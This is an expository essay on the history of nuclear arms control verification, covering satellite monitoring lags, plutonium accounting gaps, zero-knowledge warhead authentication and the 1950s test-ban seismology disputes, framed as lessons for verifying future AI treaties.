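# The lag between new weapons and the means of verifying limits on them, and what it implies for AI

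## What verification is and how the lag is measured

Arms control verification is the process by which one state judges whether another is complying with an agreement that limits weapons. It became a central problem of international politics after 1945, once the United States and the Soviet Union began building nuclear arsenals aimed at each other. Diplomats started debating proposals for inspection soon after the bomb was built, but the instruments later used for most of the checking, chiefly satellites, did not yet exist. New weapons have usually been deployed some years before a rival could count them, and states rarely accept limits they cannot check.

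When the means of checking a limit arrive years after the weapon, states often keep building in the meantime. Sometimes they limit only the part of the problem they can already see, and occasionally they sign a promise that nobody can check. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question of what happens before limits can be checked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, started from the worry that states might agree on rules for AI but have no way of knowing whether others kept them, and looked to nuclear history for lessons.

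### Why rivals want to check each other

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each own a hundred missiles. Each would be content to stop there, since a race to two hundred would cost both a great deal and leave neither safer. They agree to stop, and then B secretly starts building fifty more. If A learns of this only when the fifty are ready to fire, it may need years to catch up. If A learns of it while the first few are under construction, it can start building too, and B will have lost the agreement and gained only a few missiles. So A will keep the deal only if it expects to see B's cheating in time to respond, and the same is true of B. Even when neither side wants to cheat, Baker points out, weak monitoring gives each a reason to break the deal first, in case the other is about to.

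Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model. One state may build arms in secret while the other watches. An agreement spares both of them the cost of racing or fighting, and the value that it saves, S, is the reward the watcher can hold out for honesty. In each period a secret programme has a probability λ of succeeding. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher spots it with probability τ. Cheating costs the builder k, and success is worth G more to the builder than getting caught. With a discount factor δ, slightly below 1, on future payoffs, an agreement can hold when

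δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to forfeit, and the right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. As an invented example, let S be 10, G be 40 and k be 1, and ignore the discount. If the secret programme has one chance in ten of succeeding in each period, the watcher must be able to spot it about 22 per cent of the time. If the programme has one chance in five, the watcher must be able to spot it 62.5 per cent of the time. The monitoring never has to be perfect, but it must be much better for a weapon that a state can build quickly than for one that takes longer. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and both can watch. The watcher in their model sometimes misses a programme but never raises a false alarm, whereas real sensors do both.

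Limits on large warships in the 1920s and 1930s could be verified with almost no lag. The great powers capped these ships by treaty without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers.

Checking is not always necessary, however. In 2002 the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, in a treaty with no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it, since it only wrote down cuts that both had already announced. In the model's terms, G was close to zero, and such an agreement can hold without monitoring.

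### A closed society and the fear of spies

Most knowledge of verification comes from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to about 1990. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Soviet Union was harder to watch because the state controlled the press and kept even ordinary facts about its military secret, while American newspapers, congressional hearings and published budgets revealed a good deal about American forces.

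The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about what inspection was for. In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with the United States giving up national control in stages as the system of checks began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then working out how to enforce the ban. *The politics of verification*, part of a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that Washington considered a promise to disarm without controls an empty gesture, while Moscow considered inspection without disarmament espionage. In the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador, Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was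 still alive in the woods.

The Soviet fear had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could freely photograph the other's territory. The plan might have calmed fears of a surprise attack, but it would also have given American planners the accurate target data they lacked. By SIPRI's account, they already had the weapons for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the *transparency-security trade-off*: access good enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its secrets or its targets. Americans also worried about this. A 1951 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also force the United States to reveal more. For most of the Cold War, each side therefore had to check on the other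 from outside.

### The terms

*Monitoring* means collecting observations, such as photographs of a missile field taken from orbit. *Verification* means judging from those observations whether a country is complying with a treaty, for example whether its number of silos is within the limit. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a guide for the US Congress, describes several steps between collecting the data and reaching a judgment. Analysts interpret the data and compare it with other sources, but some doubt always remains. Political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and how to respond if it is.

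*Detection* is noticing that something happened, as when a seismometer, which records ground tremors, picks up a shock from a thousand miles away. *Identification* is determining what it was, such as whether the shock came from a bomb or an earthquake. A network of instruments can be good at detecting events but poor at identifying them.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, seismometers, radars and other sensors, which it uses without entering the other side's territory. The standard example is an American satellite passing over Soviet silos. An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a party's territory, like the visits to missile sites that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Woolf, each country would run its satellites with or without a treaty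 because it wants the intelligence anyway, while inspectors can come only under a treaty.

A *cooperative measure* is something a party does to make itself easier to monitor. Under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for example, each side had to leave certain items on display for a time so that the other's satellites could record them. A *counting rule* assigns a number or type to a visible object to stand in for what nobody can see. Two governments might agree to count every missile of a certain model as carrying ten warheads, however many it actually carries. *The Verification Issue*, a 1980s paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, explains that the agreements of the 1970s counted launchers instead of warheads because satellites could see launchers, while counting warheads required inspections that Moscow refused.

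*Breakout* means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. For example, a state might stockpile spare missiles that a treaty does not cover and then install them all within a few weeks.

### How much checking is enough

No treaty allows its parties to catch every violation. American officials in the 1970s therefore called a treaty *adequately* verifiable if their intelligence services would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, and detect it in time for an effective response. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended this standard before the Senate by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind, because any cheating large enough to change the military balance would be detected and smaller violations would not be worth the political risk.

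The difficulty is in the word "significant". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four things to weigh in deciding whether verification was adequate, none of which concerns the monitoring instruments: how friendly or hostile the states were, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefit the treaty would bring. Even where engineers can calculate the odds of detection, as they can for underground nuclear tests, the calculation does not settle how high the odds should be. According to SIPRI, a cautious detector might want a 90 per cent chance of catching a test, while a 30 per cent chance of exposure might be enough to deter a potential cheat.

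A proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material shows how widely military and political significance can differ. Its supporters would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret annual production of up to one per cent of the American stockpile. That amount was small compared with the arsenals of the time, but it was enough for at least 1,000 bombs a year. Brown remarked that a president who accepted such a figure as adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

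In the 1980s, the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. It argued that the United States should also be able to detect violations that had no military significance, because ignoring them would be politically damaging. Woolf observes that the two standards were much alike in officials' testimony for particular treaties. Some critics went further and asked for proof that no violation existed, which no instrument can provide. Amrom Katz, one of the sceptics, summed up their position: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI rightly calls this a tautology, because it would be equally true of a country that hid nothing.

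Politics can also enter less openly, when officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons call it unverifiable. SIPRI cites the Reagan administration's case against a ban on anti-satellite weapons as a likely instance. In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure the influence of politics by scoring the checking provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the exceptions were large. The ban on biological weapons scored under 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, a much later agreement on observation flights, scored over 36. Wan and colleagues attributed the exceptions to the political conditions of each negotiation. They chose the weights behind the scores themselves, at a two-day research event, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

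### Three dates and two lags

The delay for any weapon has two parts. The *detection lag* is the number of years from the weapon's first test or deployment until a rival can first monitor it. The *treaty lag* is the number of years from then until a treaty that relies on that ability enters into force.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry a warhead from one continent to another, are a convenient example. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957. In August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite returned photographs of Soviet territory for the first time. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement not to start building new land-based launchers for these missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parties checked compliance by national technical means alone. The detection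 lag was 3 years and the treaty lag 12.

Only the middle date is open to dispute, because an ability may exist before anyone trusts it. American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet missile test site in 1957, so the detection lag could be put at almost zero. But each flight violated Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot one down in 1960, so a treaty could not rely on them. There is also a case for later dates, because Washington could not tell from the first roll of satellite film alone how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A CIA collection of documents from the satellite programme includes a national estimate of Soviet long-range missile forces dated 21 September 1961, thirteen months after the first successful mission.

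The Soviet government at first condemned satellite photography as a breach of international law. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* records that it dropped the objection in 1963, without explanation. The United States did not officially admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978, six years after signing agreements that depended on it. Those agreements protected "national technical means" from interference but never defined the phrase or mentioned satellites.

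| Event taken as the start of working monitoring | Detection lag | Treaty lag |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite photographs, 1960 | 3 years | 12 years |
| National estimate of Soviet missile forces, 1961 | 4 years | 11 years |
| Soviet objection to satellites ends, 1963 | 6 years | 9 years |

Moving the middle date shifts years from one lag to the other and leaves the total at 15. The first usable results make the best marker for that date because they leave a dated record, whereas trust builds slowly and often in secret. Leaders had to trust the people who read the photographs as well as the cameras. When President Kennedy saw the first pictures of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, the experts' conviction persuaded him, not the look of the pictures, his adviser McGeorge Bundy later recalled. Under this convention, the time governments needed to gain such confidence counts toward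 the treaty lag, along with the years of negotiation and the years in which one side or the other did not want a limit. A long treaty lag is therefore weak evidence that the sensors were poor.

The last date also needs care, because signing a treaty does not bring it into force. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, never took legal effect because the United States did not ratify it, although both sides said for some years that they would respect its limits. For some weapons no treaty has followed, so the treaty lag has not ended.

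## Nuclear warheads and material, which no treaty has counted directly

The United States exploded the first nuclear bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Within eight months, American officials had a detailed plan for putting the technology under international control, but no government carried it out. More than eighty years later, no treaty limits any nuclear-armed country's total stock of warheads, and no treaty has given inspectors a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead.

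### Owning the mines instead of inspecting them

The plan came from five consultants whom a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed in January 1946. David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published their conclusions as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

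The board first tried to design an inspection system, then gave up on the idea. Making fuel for power stations and making bombs involve the same steps for most of the process. If nations kept their own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to look for bad intentions inside legal plants. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope that sustains an explosion. Those inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. Inspectors also could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

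So the board proposed that nations give up the dangerous work. An Atomic Development Authority would take over uranium mining, then the plants that made explosive material, and finally research on the explosives themselves. Nations would keep the safe activities. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the Authority did not run would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would only have to find it.

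This looked feasible in 1946 because every bomb depended on uranium. It is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can be turned into an explosive only with its help. The board wrote that the problem would have been vastly harder if a country could make a bomb from clay or iron. It did not expect anyone to reproduce fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a weapon test in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to ignite them. There was also very little past production to account for, since only the United States had made bomb material in quantity, and only for about two years.

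The plan that Baruch took to the United Nations in June 1946 kept most of this and added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Gromyko's counter-proposal would have required every state to destroy its bombs within three months of a ban taking effect, when only the United States had any. The American plan left Washington to decide when it would stop making them. In 1947 the Soviet government also accepted regular inspection of mines and plants, with special inspections where there was suspicion. But the plants would stay in national hands, and the inspectors would work under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Lilienthal's board had already judged national ownership checked by inspectors to be hopeless. The UN commission went on debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, as Mayhew and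 colleagues recount. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

Better instruments would not have settled the dispute over whether controls or disarmament should come first, and a freeze in 1946 would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build the bomb. But there was less material to track then than at any time since.

### The stock that nobody could rule out

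On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government acknowledged in a new disarmament proposal that states had "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told his allies the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, interpreted this admission as the end of Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection. They also noted that the proposal contradicted itself by still calling for complete nuclear disarmament. For the time being Moscow offered the more modest step of placing observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. The revised version that Bulganin presented at the Geneva summit in July omitted the passage about secret weapons. In September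 the American delegate, Harold Stassen, suspended his government's earlier disarmament positions, and the Western delegations called for more research into the difficulties of control that Moscow had raised.

The difficulty is one of bookkeeping, and the best public illustration of it comes from the American side. A country that has made plutonium for decades can add up what its reactors produced, subtract what it used or threw away, and compare the result with what is in its vaults. The two figures never match exactly. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the figures in tonnes are these:

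| Item | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired, 1944–2009 | 111.7 |
| Used in tests and war, decayed, discarded or transferred | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Should remain | 97.8 |
| Recorded stock | 95.4 |
| Unexplained difference | 2.4 |

The number of bombs that 2.4 tonnes could make can be estimated using the *significant quantity*, a measure used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms.

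2,400 kg ÷ 8 kg = 300

The accounts alone therefore cannot rule out a hidden stock of about 300 bombs' worth, though this does not mean that 300 bombs are missing. The department believes that much of the gap is waste that its plants under-recorded, including 0.8 tonnes that one factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. The gap stood at 2.8 tonnes in the department's 1996 accounts. In one chapter, *Plutonium Removals*, the department traced 68 per cent of that gap to the years before the late 1960s, when instruments were poorer. Workers cleaning out old buildings later found 0.4 tonnes of the missing plutonium.

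A foreign inspector would have to take much of this on trust, because the evidence is in burial pits and tanks. The amount of waste is also in dispute. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated that the weapons plants discarded about 12.7 tonnes up to 2009, while the department's estimate of the plutonium in waste is 9.7 tonnes. The 3-tonne gap is larger than the whole unexplained difference. The problem is larger in absolute terms for uranium. The United States made highly enriched uranium containing about 750 tonnes of uranium-235, the explosive isotope, for which the significant quantity is 25 kilograms. A one per cent error in that total would again equal 300 bombs' worth. The official figures also come from a government that chose to publish them and had full access to its own records. Anyone trying to find undeclared AI chips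 after years of sales would face a similar problem.

Under the 2010 New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, 300 hidden bombs would be a worry but would not overturn the balance. They would be decisive if every other state had disarmed completely. The bookkeeping problem therefore matters most for abolition and very deep cuts, and much less for treaties like New START.

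South Africa is the encouraging exception. It voluntarily gave up its small arsenal and then let the IAEA go anywhere at any time, and the agency reconstructed the history of the programme. That history was short, and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

### Checking what states declare

Part of the 1946 idea survived in a weaker form. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and open it to IAEA inspection. Under these checks, called *safeguards*, inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's books, and leave seals and cameras behind. Baker points out that material is a good thing to watch because getting it is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation. Most of these countries also had almost no nuclear material when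 their books were opened, so inspectors don't have to account for an old stockpile.

But inspectors spent most of their time at the places that states had told them about. Iraq declared some facilities and admitted inspectors to them while running a secret weapons programme that came to light only in 1991. By Baker's account, Iraq came close to building a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more of their nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared plants. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger version. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

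The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept checks on their weapons material, so those stocks have remained outside the inspection system.

### Why treaties counted missiles

A warhead can travel in a truck, and a photograph of the truck does not reveal whether its cargo is nuclear. American and Soviet negotiators therefore limited the launchers that satellites could see, and added counting rules for warheads where a treaty needed them. They also focused on launchers because they worried most about a surprise attack, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one until somebody mounts it on a missile or loads it on an aircraft.

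This choice left much of the arsenal outside the limits. The last American and Russian data exchanges under New START covered a combined 2,893 deployed warheads (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). The world total was about 12,500 in 2024 (Glaser, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, 2024). New START left out warheads in storage, retired warheads, and short-range weapons, of which the US government thinks Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

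Inspectors did once use radiation to tell weapons apart. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from a missile. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their neutron patterns differed. Inspectors could identify the missile this way, but they learned very little about the warheads inside.

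### How to confirm a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that reduced the warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that the objects being dismantled are real warheads. A country could submit a fake in a sealed container and keep the real warhead in a secret store. Inspectors cannot look inside, because the design could help another country build a better bomb or work out how to defeat this one. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says that any solution must accept real warheads, reject fakes, and reveal no secrets. It also says that fear of revealing secrets had kept warhead confirmation out of practical use for more than fifty years.

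Inspectors can look for plutonium by measuring the neutrons and gamma rays it emits, and the energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present. But a detailed measurement can also reveal secrets about a warhead, such as how much material it contains and how that material is arranged. Confirming that a place holds *no* warheads is easier, because there is nothing secret to reveal. In March 2023 a UN research institute and the Swiss army practised this at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland, using simple radiation readings and storing no data.

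The first method engineers developed for confirming that a warhead *is* present was the *information barrier*. A detector takes its full measurement inside a closed box, a processor compares the result with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a yes or a no. The criteria might be that the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium and that the plutonium is weapons grade. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The project showed that inspectors could confirm the main characteristics of weapons material without seeing the data. However, it covered only plutonium, and when it ended the parties were still unsure how to prove that the equipment gave true results.

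The host fears that the box might secretly record the design, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to give a positive result. These fears are hard to settle because modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are coarse enough to examine.

Another approach replaces agreed criteria with a reference warhead, called the *template*, which every later warhead must match. The inspector picks a deployed missile at random, and the host removes a warhead from it to serve as the template. Every comparison depends on the template being genuine, a weakness that *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges. Taking the template from a deployed missile is persuasive evidence that it is genuine,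 because a state would be rash to keep fakes on its own deterrent.

The comparison can even take place without anyone measuring the secret. Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if it convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston worked out a physical version for warheads. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, describes it in terms of photographic film, and with the inspector's choice added it runs as follows:

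1. The host prepares two films in sealed boxes. Each already carries the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would make.
2. The inspector decides at random which film goes behind the template and which behind the warhead under test.
3. A beam passes through both objects and exposes the films. A genuine warhead adds its positive image to the negative, and the film comes out a uniform grey.
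4. The inspector looks at the films. If both are uniform, the objects match. If the object is a fake, a pattern appears.

A cheating host could prepare one film to match the fake, but the inspector chooses which film goes behind it, so the host has a one in two chance of escaping detection. Over ten independent rounds, that chance falls to 1 in 1,024. Cheating also risks revealing part of the design the host wanted to hide, because it could show up on a mismatched film.

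*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the idea experimentally. The experiment used neutrons and detectors without electronics, and confirmed that two objects matched without recording their shape or composition. A cheat might still defeat a plain image by finding another material that casts a similar shadow. A 2017 experiment therefore used an isotope-sensitive method, so that a fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes of uranium or plutonium would fail.

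### What works in 2026

The 2026 experiment by Kowitt and colleagues combines several of these ideas. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so their arrival times reveal their energies, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at its own characteristic energies. A complete record of arrival times would reveal too much, so the circuit counts neutrons only in two short time windows that the parties have agreed on beforehand. The beam also passes through a foil of enriched uranium whose thickness the inspector does not know, so the counts alone reveal little. If the template and the tested object give the same counts through the same foil, they match.

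The circuit uses about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, and no digital chips. Each part is large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 handle the raw signal. In trials at a US government laboratory, plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a warhead, gave consistent results, and plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, did not match them. The researchers concede that someone could still tamper with a part at the factory, and that they have not worked out how to certify the detector, the cables or the neutron source. Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed a related zero-knowledge method.

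Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes tracking the inventory with a "passport" for each warhead. Every time a warhead moves or changes status, its owner adds an encrypted entry to a ledger, along with a mathematical proof that the change obeys the treaty. The other side can later ask the owner to open selected entries, and nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The team behind the idea showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The system depends on the owner's records being complete, because a warhead that was never entered would leave no trace in the ledger. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep accurate records, since errors could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. That is a good reason to trust the working database, but a country could still keep another one.

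Between 2007 and 2015, Britain and Norway also rehearsed procedures for verifying dismantlement, testing whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to make them. More than 25 states now belong to a partnership, founded in 2014, that develops such methods, and a UN expert group on the subject should start work in 2027.

If detection is dated from the first usable results, as it was for satellites, the lag might end with the 2016 experiment, 71 years after the first bomb. That would be generous, since matching test objects in a laboratory is not the same as being able to monitor a rival's warheads. By the stricter standard, the lag is 81 years and still growing. Part of it is now due to low demand, because governments that wanted to count warheads could have paid for the missing certification work long ago. Confirming that the warheads a state presents are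 real looks like a solvable engineering problem, but no method under development could show that the state has presented all of them.

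## Nuclear testing and the partial ban of 1963

A government can hide a stored warhead for decades, but it has to set off an explosion to find out whether a new design works. In the 1950s, tests in the open air were among the easiest military activities to detect from abroad, while small tests deep underground were among the hardest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent five years trying to ban both, but in 1963 they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, and they continued testing underground.

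### A bomb caught on filter paper

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters dozens of radioactive substances, most of them the lighter pieces left when uranium or plutonium atoms split. The wind can carry them thousands of miles, and an aircraft can collect them on filter paper held in the airstream. Chemists can date the explosion because each substance decays at its own known rate. Suppose one halves every ten days and another hardly changes over several years. If the ratio of the first to the second has fallen to a quarter of what a fresh explosion would give, the bomb went off twenty days ago. Meteorologists then trace the air back along the winds to find where it was on that date.

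In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the air force the job of detecting atomic explosions abroad. Declassified records collected by Burr (2009) show that a network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. The CIA still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers, and one of them gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter, above the alert threshold of 50. This was the 112th alert, and natural events had caused all the earlier ones.

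Northrup and Rock described what followed in a 1966 article in the CIA's classified journal. Within two weeks the Air Force flew 92 special missions, ranging from Guam to the North Pole and from California to Britain, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The Navy found debris in rainwater. Chemical analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Moscow had kept its 29 August test secret and did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting one. Analysts later rechecked the records of acoustic stations, which pick up pressure waves in the air, and found weak signals at two of them. They used these to locate the explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and to estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons, equal to 20,000 tons of TNT.

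The programme almost ran out of money in the same fortnight. A review panel had recommended a budget $1.7 million below what the programme had already committed, and by 16 September the Defense Department's research board had frozen the programme's spending. The board's chairman reversed the order because of what the planes had just found.

The detection lag for atmospheric tests was four years counted from the first American explosion in 1945, but five days counted from the first Soviet explosion. The treaty lag was fourteen years, so poor sensors cannot explain why governments took until 1963 to ban these tests. In the anniversary essays that open with Delcoigne (1973), *The Test Ban Treaty*, Frank Barnaby counted 499 nuclear explosions before the treaty, 379 of them in the atmosphere.

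### Rainier, and the loss of the debris

The debris that made atmospheric tests easy to detect also made them unpopular. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with almost twice the expected force. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Later that year radioactive rain from a Soviet test fell on Japan. Scientists and campaigners in many countries began to call for an end to testing.

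In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that a test ban needed no inspectors because other countries would detect any atomic explosion. Eisenhower replied publicly that this was true only of the largest weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes both positions, and neither side moved far from them until 1963.

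Less than a year later, the American weapons laboratories greatly weakened Bulganin's argument. On 19 September 1957 they set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb, code-named Rainier, deep enough under the Nevada desert that no radioactive material escaped. They wanted to avoid the delays caused by fallout rules, which had forced testers to wait up to three weeks for a safe wind. But with nothing for a filter to catch, the only evidence available at a distance was a tremor in the ground.

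*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), by Richards, a seismologist, and Zavales, a Defense Department official, describes the confusion this caused. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. But the Alaskan record contained many other wiggles of the same size that day. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. An observer has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, locate the event, and then decide whether it was a bomb.

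Scientists in the 1950s had only one method for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing some of the surrounding rock and pulling the rest, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In practice the first movement is often too faint to tell from background noise. Other methods came too late to affect the talks.

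### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the West did the same. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed that scientists from both sides meet to study how to detect tests. Khrushchev, who had just become premier, objected that a test ban was a political question, then agreed. The Soviet government expected the scientists to work out the details of a treaty it considered certain, while Washington wanted them to find out whether a treaty was possible.

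The experts met in Geneva on 1 July. They agreed quickly about tests in the air and in the oceans, which can be detected by their debris, radio waves and sound. For underground tests, they had data from only one nuclear explosion, Rainier. The Soviet delegation thought theory and records of ordinary TNT explosions could make up for the missing data, while the Americans thought the Rainier readings were too inconsistent to rely on.

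The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts, relying on existing earthquake stations for underground tests. The British and Americans objected that a country that might cheat would control its own earthquake stations, and could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet delegation called unacceptable. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

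Everyone accepted a version of Penney's plan, and the conference ended on 21 August. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify. The Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans 100. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while Moscow wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts also did not discuss how a government might hide a test. Edward Teller, a physicist who led the campaign for continued testing, wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" in a contest with the police.

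The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of formal negotiations on 31 October. All three powers hurried through more tests before the deadline.

### Hardtack II and the big hole

Those last American tests, called Hardtack II, included eight underground explosions. Only two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave useful seismic data. From these, American seismologists concluded that they had overrated the strength of Rainier's signal. A weaker signal meant that analysts would have to distinguish a bomb of a given size from smaller earthquakes, which are far more common than large ones. The seismologists also decided that the first movement of the ground had to be three times as strong as the noise, instead of twice as strong. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network could identify 90 per cent of events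 only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists understood the true figure for those two countries to be about zero. Romney had made a ban look harder to verify than it was by overestimating how many earthquakes occur and underestimating both what a network could detect and how strong a signal a bomb makes.

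The Soviet scientists noticed some of the weaknesses at the time. They pointed out that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure the explosions' size. They also wanted to leave out stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, because a layer of rock that slows and weakens the waves lowered those readings and so the average. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the Air Force classified its work on earthquake numbers so highly that several years passed before anyone re-examined it and found the mistake. Soviet negotiators weakened their case by at first refusing to discuss the new data, arguing that the seismometers were not the model specified at Geneva.

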